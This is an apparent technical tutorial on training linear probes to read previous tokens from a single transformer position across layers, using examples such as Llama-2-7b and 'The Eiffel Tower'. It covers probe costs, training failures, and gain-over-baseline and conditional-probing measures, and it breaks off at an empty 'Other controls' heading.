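# Reading Earlier Tokens from a Single Position in a Transformer, Layer by Layer

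## What one position in a transformer holds

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It keeps one vector (a list of numbers) for each token, or piece of text, in its input and updates every vector layer by layer. At the start, a token's vector contains nothing about the tokens before it. A few layers later, researchers can often recover the preceding token from that vector with a very simple classifier. How far back this works, and in which layers, is evidence about how a language model moves information from earlier tokens to later positions.

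### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Before a transformer processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Llama-2-7b, a 2023 model from Meta, has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens. Common words usually get one token and rarer words get several. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, list the tokens of "The Eiffel Tower" as *The*, *E*, *iff*, *el*, *Tower*. "The Eiffel Tower is" has six tokens. A token's position, written *t*, is its place in the input, so *Tower* is at position 5.

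The model then looks up each token in an embedding matrix, a table with one row of learned numbers for every vocabulary entry. Pythia-70m, a small open model, has 50,304 entries. In the example in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026), *The* is number 510, so row 510 becomes the starting vector at that position. Some models add a second vector that encodes the position number. Others, including Pythia and Llama, encode position during the attention step instead.

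A stack of layers follows. Each layer has an attention block and an MLP block (a multilayer perceptron, which is a small feed-forward network), and each block adds its output to the vector already there. In the form that Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, use, with slightly different letters, the update is

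$$h_t^{(l+1)} = h_t^{(l)} + a_t^{(l+1)} + m_t^{(l+1)}$$

where $h_t^{(l)}$ is the vector at position *t* after layer *l*, and *a* and *m* are the outputs of the next layer's attention and MLP blocks. Applying the rule from the embedding upward gives

$$h_t^{(l)} = h_t^{(0)} + \sum_{k=1}^{l}\left(a_t^{(k)} + m_t^{(k)}\right)$$

Each block reads from the vector at a position and adds to it, so the vector is a running total. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call it the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel between blocks, since it does no processing of its own. They preferred this name to "embedding" partly because they believed that some of the stream often holds information about tokens other than the one at that position. What a block adds stays in the stream unless a later block removes it.

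A hidden state is the value of the residual stream at one position after one layer. A 32-layer model with our six tokens as input has 192 hidden states, plus the six embeddings it started from.

### Attention is the only route between positions

The MLP block computes its output at each position from the vector at that position alone. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) includes this in its formal description of the architecture. Information moves between positions only through attention.

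An attention block consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies every vector by learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. To update position *t*, the head takes the dot product of the query at *t* with the key at each position it may read, and turns these scores into weights that sum to one. It then averages the values with those weights, multiplies the result by an output matrix, and adds it to the stream at *t*. Leaving out a normalization step, the head's contribution in layer *l*+1 is

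$$W_O \sum_j A_{t,j}\, W_V\, h_j^{(l)}$$

The weights *A* determine where the information comes from, while the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what gets moved and how it is written to the destination position. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two are separable.

Before layer 1, the vector at *Tower* is the embedding of *Tower*, the same row of the table that the model would use in "the Willis Tower". It does not depend on *E*, *iff* or *el*. If the two *Tower* vectors later differ because of the words before them, attention must have caused the difference. The heads of layer 1 read the other positions' embeddings directly. From layer 2 onward, the heads read vectors that already mix information from several positions, so information from *E* may reach *Tower* in one step or through *el*.

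Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, observed this in a toy case. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences of random numbers, where the correct output at some positions was the sum of a sine function of each of the ten preceding numbers. Before the first layer, the vector at a position correlated only with the number at that position. After the first layer, it also correlated with the sine of that number, but not with the sines from earlier positions. After the second layer, it correlated with all ten sines.

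An attention mask sets which positions a head may read. In a causal model, position *t* reads only itself and earlier positions, and later positions get zero weight. GPT, Llama and Pythia models are causal, and their developers train them to predict the next token. In such a model, the hidden state at *Tower* depends on the first five tokens but not on *is*. In a bidirectional model, such as Google's BERT, every position can read the whole input, so the hidden state at *Tower* can also depend on *is*. Developers usually train bidirectional models by replacing some tokens with a placeholder and having the model predict the originals. The replaced tokens are also called "masked", but this masking is separate from the attention mask.

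### Two jobs for one vector

In a causal model every position has to help predict the token that comes next. The last layer's vector at *Tower* goes through the unembedding matrix, which turns it into a score for each token in the vocabulary. The same position also has to store context, because later positions compute keys and values from its hidden states. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, show both jobs in the training signal. Write $\mathcal{L}_j$ for the loss on the prediction made at position *j*, *T* for the length of the text, and $\theta_i$ for the model's weights as applied at position *i*. The gradient that passes through position *i* is

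$$\frac{1}{T-1}\left[\nabla_{\theta_i}\mathcal{L}_i + \sum_{j=i+1}^{T-1}\nabla_{\theta_i}\mathcal{L}_j\right]$$

The first term and the sum both adjust the same numbers. The first term improves the prediction of the next token, while the sum improves the information position *i* makes available to later positions.

There is decent evidence that storing context and predicting the next token interfere with each other when one position does both. Monea and colleagues built a variant with an extra slot after each token, so that one slot stores context and the other predicts. Its loss was lower than the standard transformer's at all five sizes they trained, from 53 million to 1.7 billion parameters, by 0.042 nats per token at the smallest and 0.068 at the largest. (A nat is the unit of log loss with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) The extra slot also adds computation, so they trained a control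 with the additional step but no split. The control also improved on the standard model, but its loss was still about 0.02 nats higher than the split version's.

Storing information for later positions is a reason to keep a record of earlier tokens in a position's vector. Rai and colleagues give the example of a text that contains "Mr Dursley", with the name split into *D*, *urs* and *ley*, and later reaches "Mr D" again. To continue with *urs*, the model can find a position whose vector records that *D* came just before it. Previous-token heads, which attend mainly to the position just before the current one, write that record. If a later block erased it from the vector at *urs*, heads in the blocks above could not use it to find that position.

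Next-token prediction, by contrast, favors discarding information about earlier tokens, at least near the top of the network. An earlier token matters for prediction only as far as it changes the odds of the next one, and the residual stream has limited room. Elhage and colleagues point out that halfway up a 50-layer model, the layers below contain about 100 MLP neurons for every dimension of the stream. They also saw hints that some neurons and heads clear old information by writing its negative. Storing context for later positions in the last layer's output is useless, because attention reads the vectors that enter a layer, so no later position reads that output.

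In *Which State Should Prediction Read?* (Kim, 2026), the loss of a classifier trained to name the previous token rose from 2.16 nats at layer 10 of a 12-layer transformer to 3.98 at layer 12. When Kim gave storage and prediction separate stacks of layers, the previous token stayed much easier to read at the top of the storage stack than at the top of the prediction stack. These models are small. The 12-layer one has 92 million parameters outside the vocabulary tables.

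Training for next-token prediction can lead a position to store information that its own prediction doesn't need. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) tested this with a task in two halves. The first half was random tokens, and the second repeated whichever tokens had most often followed "A" in the first. During the first half, knowing that the preceding token is "A" doesn't help predict the next one, yet linear classifiers could read this information from the vectors. The gradient from later positions caused part of this, and weight sharing caused the rest. The model applies the same weights at every position, so a feature that is useful at one position tends to appear at others. Models trained without the gradient from later positions could not learn the task.

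The evidence from ordinary text is less clear-cut. Wu and colleagues trained small language models without that gradient and found that they performed only slightly worse, which suggests that features useful for the next token mostly serve later positions as well. The drop grew with model size and was no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters. Being able to read an earlier token from a position is therefore weak evidence that training pushed the model to save it for later.

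### Offsets and linear probes

Measuring any of this requires a way to say which token one is looking for. The offset is the distance from the probed position to the target token. Seen from *Tower*, the offsets are:

| Offset | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | The | E | iff | el | Tower | is |

The previous token is *el*, a fragment. Recovering the whole name "Eiffel" from the vector at *Tower* takes three offsets.

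The instrument is a linear probe, which Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced for image classifiers. A probe computes

$$\text{softmax}(W h + b)$$

where *h* is a hidden state and *W* has one row for each possible answer. For earlier tokens, that means one row per vocabulary entry. Each row produces a score, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts *W* and *b* and leaves the model alone. Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network.

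A token at some offset is linearly readable if a probe predicts it on held-out text better than a baseline that does not see the hidden state. The comparison is necessary because text is predictable, so a guesser that sees only the word *Tower* will sometimes correctly guess *el* as the token before it.

The reason for using such a weak classifier is that a strong enough one might find everything. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in causal transformers with smooth components, random initialization and ordinary gradient training, two different prompts give different vectors at the last position with probability one. Billions of comparisons in six language models found no two prompts with the same vector. A causal model computes the vector at *Tower* exactly as if the text ended there, so the result covers every position.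 In principle, one can therefore determine *The*, *E*, *iff* and *el* from that one vector. However, the paper's recovery algorithm needs the vectors at all positions, and the paper leaves efficient recovery from a single vector to future work.

How useful information is also depends on its form. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion beside a printout of raw image data. The printout contains more information, but only the photograph would help a person recognize the danger in time to run.

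A transformer can easily use information stored in linear form, because its blocks start with linear maps. An attention head multiplies the residual stream by query, key and value matrices, and the MLP and the unembedding also start with a matrix multiplication. If a linear probe can recover *el* at *Tower*, a head in the next layer might be able to do so as well. The probe's success doesn't guarantee this, since a head often works with only 64 or 128 dimensions and the probe has a row for every token.

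Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that a transformer must encode features linearly if the components that read them are linear. They trained a two-layer transformer on modular division, replacing the usual output matrix with a nonlinear network. The model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same vectors reached about 20%. This supports the idea that how vectors are read affects how information is encoded in them. However, their theorem assumes that the features are already linearly decodable, so it can't be used to predict which earlier tokens will be.

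A hidden state is a sum of block outputs, but each output is a nonlinear function of the block's input because of the MLP and the normalization steps. If a vector is added at layer 5, the state at layer 20 is not the old state plus that vector, since every block in between has responded to the change. So the fact that a head added *el* to the stream does not show that *el* is still there to read. John Hewitt rejects this kind of inference in an undated note, *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*. He advises researchers to judge interpretability methods by their results and to stop citing the architecture in their support.

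In the running example, a layer-1 head that attends only to *el* adds the same vector to the stream every time, which a probe can easily detect. Later blocks may then combine the fragments into a representation of the landmark and overwrite the copy. Feucht and colleagues found a sharp early drop in probe accuracy at the last token of words and names, which they call erasure.

A successful probe also does not show that the model uses what the probe reads. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained small transformers to find one digit of a number *N* written in base *B*, with *D* giving the digit's place. At the position that holds *D*, linear probes recovered the quotient $N/B^D$, explaining 96% of its variance. The researchers then replaced what the output positions read from that position with the equivalent from another problem. If the other problem differed only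 in *N* or only in *B*, the answer never changed. If it differed only in *D*, the model gave the other problem's answer 99.84% of the time. The output therefore did not depend on getting the quotient from that position, even though probes could read it there. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports the reverse in image transformers that count objects, where middle-layer vectors influenced the count even though probes could barely read the count from them.

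A study of a position needs to measure how many earlier tokens a linear probe can read there, beyond those a good guesser would get right anyway. It also needs to find the layers at which each token becomes readable and fades, and whether the model uses these tokens.

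## Training a probe for each distance back and each layer

A probe covers one layer and one offset. To find out where in the network the vector at *Tower* gains and loses *el*, a researcher trains a probe for offset −1 at every layer and compares their scores. Reading *iff* and *E* takes two more sets of probes, for offsets −2 and −3. The procedure has six steps:

1. Collect text and divide it, by document, into a training set, a validation set and a test set.
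2. Run the language model over the text and save the hidden state at every position and layer.
3. Pick a layer and an offset, and pair each saved vector with the token at that offset. For offset −1, the vector at *Tower* gets the label *el*.
4. Train a softmax classifier on the pairs from the training set. Use the validation set to choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each update.
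5. Score the classifier on the test set, then go back to step 3 for the next layer or offset.
6. Plot the scores against layer, with one line per offset.

Write *i* for the offset, $x_{t+i}$ for the token there, and *N* for the number of training positions. Training minimizes the log loss

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_t \log p_i^{(l)}\left(x_{t+i}\mid h_t^{(l)}\right)$$

where $p_i^{(l)}$ is the probability that the probe for layer *l* and offset *i* assigns. Only the labels change from one offset to the next, so all offsets can share one set of saved vectors.

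The training and test sets should come from different documents because neighboring positions share most of their context. Splitting positions at random would put vectors from the same sentences in both sets, making the test scores too high.

### A worked case with two Llama models

Feucht and colleagues trained probes of this kind for Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, a later model with a vocabulary four times as large. They used offsets from −3 to +1 at 34 depths: the embedding, the output of each of the 32 layers, and the network's final output before the unembedding.

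They trained the probes on a random sample of 428,000 tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text. They chose the settings by random search on another 279,000 tokens and tested on 273,000 unseen ones. They trained each probe for 16 passes over the training text with AdamW, a standard optimizer, at a learning rate of 0.1.

The batch size was 4 documents in the training code by Feucht (2024), and each document has a few hundred tokens. The training file's name in the repository of Feucht and colleagues suggests that it holds 1,000 documents. If so, 16 epochs come to 4,000 updates. Using batches of four tokens instead would result in hundreds of times as many updates, each much noisier.

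The hidden states of Llama-2-7b have 4,096 dimensions and its vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so a probe has 4,096 × 32,000, or about 131 million, weights. The published probes leave out the bias *b*. Thirty-four depths and five offsets make 170 probes per model, with about 22 billion weights in total, more than three times as many as Llama-2-7b itself. Each probe took 6 to 8 hours to train on one RTX A6000 graphics card, so the full set for one model takes between 1,020 and 1,360 GPU-hours, or six to eight weeks on a single card. The saved vectors for the training set take up only 3.5 gigabytes per depth, at two bytes per number.

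A probe with 131 million weights trained on 428,000 examples has about 300 weights per example. It can memorize much of its training set, so its training accuracy provides almost no useful evidence.

The size of the vocabulary accounts for most of the compute needed to train the probes. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) describes 720 probes that read single digits from four-layer models trained on arithmetic. Each probe had ten possible answers and took about a minute to train, and all 720 took about 12 GPU-hours.

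### Probes with fewer weights

Merging rare tokens into a single class reduces the computation needed to train the probes. Kim kept the 8,192 most common tokens and merged the rest into one class, "other". This makes the task easier, because the probe only has to recognize that a token is rare, not identify it. Kim's losses are therefore not comparable with losses over a full vocabulary.

Another option is to reuse the model's own embedding table. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, trained a square matrix *M* and a bias *b* at each layer to map the hidden state back to the space of input embeddings. They then scored every vocabulary token by how well its embedding $e_v$ matched the result. Leaving out the scaling of vectors to unit length, the score is

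$$s_v = e_v^\top (M h + b)$$

This is a softmax classifier whose weight matrix must equal the embedding table times *M*, whereas the rows of an ordinary probe's weight matrix can take any values. The table compares their sizes.

| Probe | Matrix | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens, Llama-3-8b | 4,096 × 128,256 | 525 million |
| All tokens, Llama-2-7b | 4,096 × 32,000 | 131 million |
| Square map to the embeddings, either model | 4,096 × 4,096 | 17 million |
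| 8,192 tokens plus "other", Kim's 12-layer model | 768 × 8,193 | 6 million |

A second advantage of the square map is that it can identify tokens that never appeared in its training text, because all tokens share *M*. It also suits the output of a previous-token head in layer 1, which is the embedding of *el* multiplied by two fixed matrices. But if later layers re-encode *el* in a direction unrelated to its embedding, an ordinary probe can learn that direction and the square map may not. The square map's failure is therefore weaker evidence that the token is gone than an ordinary probe's failure.

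Rizwan and colleagues used this design only for the current token. They initialized *M* to the identity matrix and added a small penalty for moving away from it. That makes sense at offset 0, because the residual stream starts out as the current token's embedding. At offset −1, information about the earlier token arrives through an attention head's matrices, so there is no reason to expect the best *M* to be close to the identity.

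Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, also mapped BERT's hidden states back to input embeddings. They trained the map to reproduce the embedding, then looked up the nearest neighbour of the map's output. The dataset was small, with 21,723 tokens in 408 inputs, and the square map has only about 590,000 weights. They measured distance both in a straight line and as the angle between vectors, and the angle worked better.

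Two features of this design inflate its scores compared with those of a full-vocabulary probe. The lookup considered only tokens in the same input, 58 on average, so a random guess is right about once in 58 tries. BERT's input embeddings also include a vector for each token's position, so a map that correctly predicts a neighboring token's position can pick the right token without any information about which token it is.

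### Measures that do not name the token

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, used a method that needs no training. They picked 100 words at random from the 5,000 most frequent and collected 1,000 occurrences of each. For every occurrence, they found the closest hidden states at the same layer and counted how many had the same token next to them. If the vectors closest to our *Tower* also come from "Eiffel Tower", the preceding token has a large effect on where the vector lies.

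Checking whether a vector's nearest neighbors have the same previous token avoids the problems of training a probe, but it measures something narrower than readability. Distance adds up differences over all dimensions, so a previous token stored as small values in a few dimensions barely changes it, even though a probe or an attention head could read that token. The result also depends on the word. Nearly every occurrence of *York* follows *New*, so neighboring *York* vectors would agree on the previous token even if they contained no information about it.

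In the same paper, Voita and colleagues estimated mutual information, which measures in nats how much knowing the hidden state reduces uncertainty about a token. They gathered 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent words and word pieces, sorted their vectors into 10,000 clusters, and calculated the mutual information between cluster label and token. They did this for current and output tokens, but the same calculation would work for preceding ones.

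Mutual information doesn't assume any particular kind of classifier, which is a weakness for this purpose. Nikolaou and colleagues' proof that different prompts give different vectors implies that, in a typical causal model, the exact mutual information between the vector and the previous token equals that token's full entropy, at least at every layer above the first few. An estimate that falls with depth therefore reflects the clustering, which keeps large differences between vectors and discards small ones. Voita and colleagues describe estimating mutual information from finite samples as challenging, and use other methods in the rest of their paper.

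Probes can also predict properties of a nearby word instead of its identity. Klafka and Ettinger (2020), in *Spying on your neighbors*, generated five-word sentences such as "The lawyer questioned the judge" and trained classifiers to predict a property of one word from the vector at another. The properties included whether the subject was singular or plural, whether it was animate, and the verb's tense. Each task had 4,000 training sentences and 1,000 test sentences.

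The advantage is that the sentences can be controlled. Klafka and Ettinger balanced them so that fixed word vectors, which ignore context, scored at chance for every word except the target. This rules out guessing from the probed word alone, which is difficult to rule out with natural text. Property classifiers can also detect a partial record. They often scored close to 100%, while a classifier that had to pick the word itself out of 30 candidates scored much better than chance but well below 100%. However, a vector can mark the subject as plural and animate without identifying it as *lawyers*, so property scores can't show how many tokens are readable.

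Klafka and Ettinger used MLPs rather than linear probes as classifiers, and got similar results with one hidden layer of 1,024 units, three layers of 20 and three layers of 1,024. Brunner and colleagues found almost no difference between a linear map and an MLP when they compared angles. An MLP probe is still useful as a second test where a linear probe fails, because it may find a token that the model has re-encoded. It is a poor first choice because its success is weaker evidence that the next attention head could use the token.

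For counting earlier tokens, the full softmax probe is the best of these designs when there is enough compute to train it. It predicts the exact token and doesn't assume which direction the model stores it in. The square map is a reasonable substitute for a first pass over many layers.

### Accuracy or log loss

Top-1 accuracy is the share of test positions where the probe's highest-scoring token is the right one. Feucht and colleagues plot this measure, which is easy to interpret but depends only on which token ranks first. Suppose a probe gives *el*, the right token, a probability of 0.4 at one layer and its closest rival 0.3, and the two probabilities swap at the next layer. The prediction goes from right to wrong, while the log loss rises only from 0.92 to 1.20 nats. Conversely, if the probability of *el* falls from 0.95 to 0.45 but *el* still ranks first, accuracy doesn't change.

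Log loss reflects such changes. It also converts to a typical probability, since $e^{-\text{loss}}$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the probe gave the correct tokens. For the previous token, this probability fell from about 11.5% to 1.9% over the last two layers of Kim's 12-layer transformer. Subtracting the probe's loss from a baseline's loss also shows how many nats the hidden state contributed.

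The weakness of log loss is that it penalizes confident mistakes very heavily. If a probe gives the correct token a probability of one in a million, that single prediction adds 13.8 nats, about as much as 15 predictions that give the correct token a probability of 0.4. An overfitted probe can therefore have good accuracy and a terrible log loss. It is best to report both, as Rizwan and colleagues do, and to be suspicious if the two curves show a token fading at different points.

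Commas and words like *the* make up a large part of any text, so with either metric, an overall curve mostly shows how well the probe recovers those tokens. A researcher interested in names has to score them separately.

### How training failures show in the curves

With 428,000 training tokens, each entry in Llama-2-7b's vocabulary has about 13 examples on average. For Llama-3-8b the figure is about 3. Real text is far more uneven than that, and many tokens never occur in the sample. The gradient of the loss shows what happens to them. For the row $w_v$ that scores token *v*, it is

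$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_t \left(p_v - \mathbb{1}[x_{t+i}=v]\right) h_t^{(l)}$$

where $p_v$ is the probability the probe gives *v* at position *t*, and the second term is 1 if *v* is the correct answer and 0 otherwise. If *v* is never the answer, training only ever pushes its score down, and the probe will almost never choose it.

Missing tokens limit accuracy at every layer. This limit is best checked on the embedding at offset 0, where a good linear classifier should identify nearly every token, so any shortfall comes from the probe.

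Rare tokens could also produce a false drop on names, if names contain more of them. To check this for the erasure effect, Feucht and colleagues counted how often the test sequences occurred in the probes' training text. The median was zero both for the subjects of factual prompts and for other sequences, and removing the few non-subject sequences that occurred often did not change the result. The first and middle tokens of the subjects also showed no comparable drop, although they come from the same names.

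Undertrained probes are harder to spot, because an undertrained probe and an absent token both give low scores. If only some probes failed to train, the curve has isolated dips. Neighboring layers usually hold similar vectors, so a score that collapses at layer 14 and recovers at layer 15 is probably an accident of training. Klafka and Ettinger trained each classifier 50 times and excluded the occasional run that scored at or below chance in a setting where the others did well. At 6 to 8 hours per probe, few people have time for 50 repeats, but they can retrain the probes at the layers where the score dips.

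If all the probes are undertrained, the whole curve is too low but may still look smooth. One way to check for this is to vary the amount of training data. Brunner and colleagues trained an MLP on layer 11 with 50%, 80%, 90% and all of their data, and it identified 74%, 80%, 81% and 82% of the tokens, respectively. They concluded that more data would not help much, which seems a little optimistic, since going from half the data to all of it had added eight points.

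The unembedding provides another check, because it is a trained linear classifier for the next token. Kim's next-token probe on the last layer of the 12-layer transformer had a loss of 3.69 nats. The model's own loss was about 2.87, even though it had to choose from the full vocabulary, so the probe missed a better linear readout. Probes for earlier tokens may fall short by a similar amount, but there is no unembedding to compare them with. Kim also tested that every final next-token probe did worse than the model's own output.

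If the hidden states are much larger at some layers than at others, using one learning rate for every layer can leave some probes undertrained. Probe performance will then vary across layers for reasons unrelated to the tokens. Kim avoided this by standardizing each dimension before training.

Start-of-text tokens have the opposite effect and make scores too high. Llama models put the same special marker before every text, so at the first real token, a probe for offset −1 only has to detect that the text has just begun. This hardly matters in documents of several hundred tokens, but in a ten-token prompt it affects one position in ten. Feucht and colleagues found that their offset −1 probes recovered the marker at high rates, and 55% of their factual prompts began with the subject. They removed those cases from the offset −1 plot for the first tokens of subjects because the curve would otherwise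 have been much too high. The same problem occurs at the second token for offset −2 and the third for offset −3.

When a probe is used on layers other than the one it was trained on, its accuracy can fall with distance from that layer. Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map on layer 1 of BERT to recover the current token and tested it on every layer. Its success rate fell below 70% at layers 11 and 12. A map trained on layer 12 recovered 94% of the tokens there, so most of the apparent loss came from a change in how BERT encodes the token. The layer-12 map also worked well on earlier layers, so a probe that transfers well in one direction may not do so in the other. Inconsistent layer numbering can also lead to a probe being used on the wrong layer. Feucht and colleagues number the embedding layer −1 and the first layer's output 0, while many programs number the embedding layer 0. Loading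 a probe one layer off may lower its accuracy only slightly, which makes the error easy to miss.

Finally, the test text may differ from the training text. Feucht and colleagues trained on the Pile but found the sharpest erasure in short factual prompts, such as "Mount Passel is in Antarctica". On unseen Pile text, accuracy for current and previous tokens declined more gradually. Other tokens in the factual prompts did not show the sharp drop, and the last tokens of names in ordinary Wikipedia articles did, which is evidence against the short templates being the cause. A Llama model gives a token the same embedding in every text. If the offset-0 probe's accuracy at the embedding differs between two test sets, the cause is therefore which tokens they contain and how well the probe learned them, but a gap that opens only after several layers needs another explanation.

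## Separating what the model stores from what can be guessed

A probe can predict the previous token correctly even when the model has not stored it in the vector. For example, a probe that can identify the current token as *York* from the vector will learn to predict *New*. If *New* precedes *York* 90% of the time and *of* precedes it the other 10% (invented figures), the probe will be right 90% of the time on *York*, and it would be just as accurate on a model with no attention.

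The remaining cases are more informative. If the probe outputs *of* at *York* in "the Duke of York", the word *York* alone can't explain that output, so attention must have brought in information about the context.

### The gain over guessing

The solution is to measure how well one can guess the previous token from the current one, and to give the hidden state credit only for the improvement. Let *q* be the best available predictor that sees only the current token, and let *N* now count test positions. The gain at layer *l* is the log loss of *q* minus the log loss of the probe:

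$$G_{-1}^{(l)} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_t \log q(x_{t-1}\mid x_t) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_t \log p_{-1}^{(l)}(x_{t-1}\mid h_t^{(l)})$$

The simplest *q* comes from reversed bigram counts. One counts how often each token comes just before *York* in a large body of text, divides by the number of times *York* occurs, and reserves a little probability for pairs that never occur.

With the invented figures, the best guesser's loss at *York* averages 0.33 nats. No probe can have a loss below zero, so the gain at *York* can't exceed 0.33 nats, even if the model stores the previous token perfectly. A small gain therefore doesn't show that the model has discarded *New*.

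Kim reports that in the 12-layer transformer, the bigram baseline for the previous token has a loss of 5.236 nats, and the probe at layer 10 has a loss of 2.16 nats. The gain is 3.08 nats, or about 4.4 bits. The table also includes the last layer, an untrained copy of the network, and a uniform guess over Kim's 8,193 classes.

| Predictor of the previous token | Loss (nats) | Gain (nats) | Typical probability of the right token |
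|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 9.01 | −3.77 | 0.01% |
| Probe, untrained network, layer 12 | 7.11 | −1.87 | 0.08% |
| Bigram baseline | 5.24 | 0 | 0.5% |
| Probe, layer 12 | 3.98 | 1.26 | 1.9% |
| Probe, layer 10 | 2.16 | 3.08 | 11.5% |

The measured gain depends on the baseline. The term "gain" comes from *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020), which measured how much BERT's vectors reveal about a word's part of speech beyond what the word itself reveals. The paper tried two baselines that use only the word. One used fastText vectors, pretrained on a large amount of text, and the other learned its word vectors from scratch. With the same BERT probe, the gain for Turkish was −0.13 bits over the fastText baseline and +0.52 bits over the other. The true gain can't be negative here, because BERT's vector also identifies the word.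 The estimate was negative because the probe had too little training data to extract all the relevant information from the vector.

An undertrained probe lowers the gain and a poor baseline inflates it, so it makes sense to try several baselines and keep the one with the lowest validation loss. A second candidate is a probe on the embedding layer, where the vectors contain no context yet. Kim also used this baseline. This probe has the same form and training data as the others, but it learns word pairs only from that data, while bigram counts can come from billions of tokens. A linear probe on a few hundred or a few thousand dimensions also can't reproduce every possible bigram table.

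### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, provide the theory behind this subtraction. They measure information relative to a family $\mathcal{V}$ of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes. The remaining uncertainty about *Y* given *X* is the lowest expected log loss that any member of the family can reach:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid X) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[X](Y)\right]$$

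The usable information is the reduction from the loss without *X*, which is $I_{\mathcal{V}}(X\to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid X)$. If the baseline and the probe belong to the same family, the term $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ cancels, and the gain estimates

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h_t^{(l)}\to x_{t-1}) - I_{\mathcal{V}}(x_t\to x_{t-1})$$

If the family contains every possible function, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two with an encrypted message. The encrypted message and the plain text have the same mutual information with the sender's plans, but a reader without the key learns almost nothing from the encrypted version. Decrypting it creates usable information, although no computation can create mutual information.

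Usable information is the better measure for comparing layers, because exact mutual information with the previous token is the same at almost every layer of a causal transformer, as the proof by Nikolaou and colleagues implies. When measured with linear probes, usable information can rise when a layer puts a token into a simpler form and fall when it scrambles the token.

Xu and colleagues also give bounds on the estimation error, which typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. The bounds loosen as the family becomes more flexible. They guarantee little for a probe with 131 million weights trained on 428,000 tokens, so the held-out test matters more.

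### Giving the probe the current token

The plain gain is flawed because it compares a baseline that is given the current token with a probe that must recover it from the vector. Suppose the vector at *York* records only that the previous token was an adjective. Together with *York*, that is enough to identify *New*. If a later layer overwrites *York* but keeps the record of the adjective, the probe can no longer distinguish *New* from other adjectives, so the gain falls.

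*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) fixes this by giving the baseline's input, the current token, to both probes. The first probe also gets the hidden state, and the second gets a vector of zeros instead. The conditional gain is the second probe's loss minus the first's. With ideal training it can't be negative, because the first probe can put zero weight on the hidden state, so a clearly negative value means that training went wrong.

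They tested the method on part-of-speech information in RoBERTa, a bidirectional model similar to BERT. This information appeared to decay in later layers when measured by the plain difference. The conditional version showed that only the part available from the word itself was fading, while the part from context lasted much deeper into the network.

Feucht and colleagues report the erasure effect using raw accuracy for previous tokens. The test tokens are the same at every layer, so the predictability of the text can't by itself explain a drop between layers. But accuracy for the current token also drops at the last token of a name. If a probe had been guessing *el* from *Tower*, part of the drop at offset −1 could come from the loss of *Tower*. That explanation would fail if the conditional gain dropped just as sharply.

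For Llama-2-7b, adding the current token's embedding to the input doubles the probe to 262 million weights. A cheaper option is to add the log of the bigram probabilities to the probe's scores:

$$\text{softmax}\left(W h_t^{(l)} + b + \log q(\cdot\mid x_t)\right)$$

If *W* and *b* start at zero, the probe's initial loss equals the baseline's, and training lowers it only where the hidden state helps.

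### Tokens farther back

At *Tower*, a probe for offset −2 might find *el* in the vector and guess *iff* from it. Compared with a baseline that sees only *Tower*, this would look like a record of *iff*. To test for a separate record, one gives the tokens in between to both the baseline and the probe. Writing *L* for the log loss of predicting the token before the bar from what follows it, the gain for offset −*k* becomes

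$$G_{-k}^{(l)} = L(x_{t-k}\mid x_{t-k+1},\dots,x_t) - L(x_{t-k}\mid h_t^{(l)}, x_{t-k+1},\dots,x_t)$$

These gains can be added together. By the chain rule of probability, the log loss for the run *E*, *iff*, *el* is the loss for *el*, plus the loss for *iff* given *el*, plus the loss for *E* given both. The sum of the three gains is therefore the information, in nats, that the vector adds about the whole run. Summing gains over the current token alone would count the same information more than once.

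Counting doesn't work as a baseline for distant tokens. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about a billion possible pairs and 33 trillion possible triples, so most triples never occur even in a huge corpus. A small language model trained on reversed text, and limited to the *k* tokens after the target, can replace the counts.

Even this baseline doesn't rule out every guess. The vector at *Tower* may hold *E* and *iff*, and a probe could infer *el* from those. Giving the baseline all the tokens before the target as well would make *el* nearly certain, so no probe could show much gain. Adding tokens to the baseline therefore makes it harder to detect the ones the vector stores.

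### Other controls

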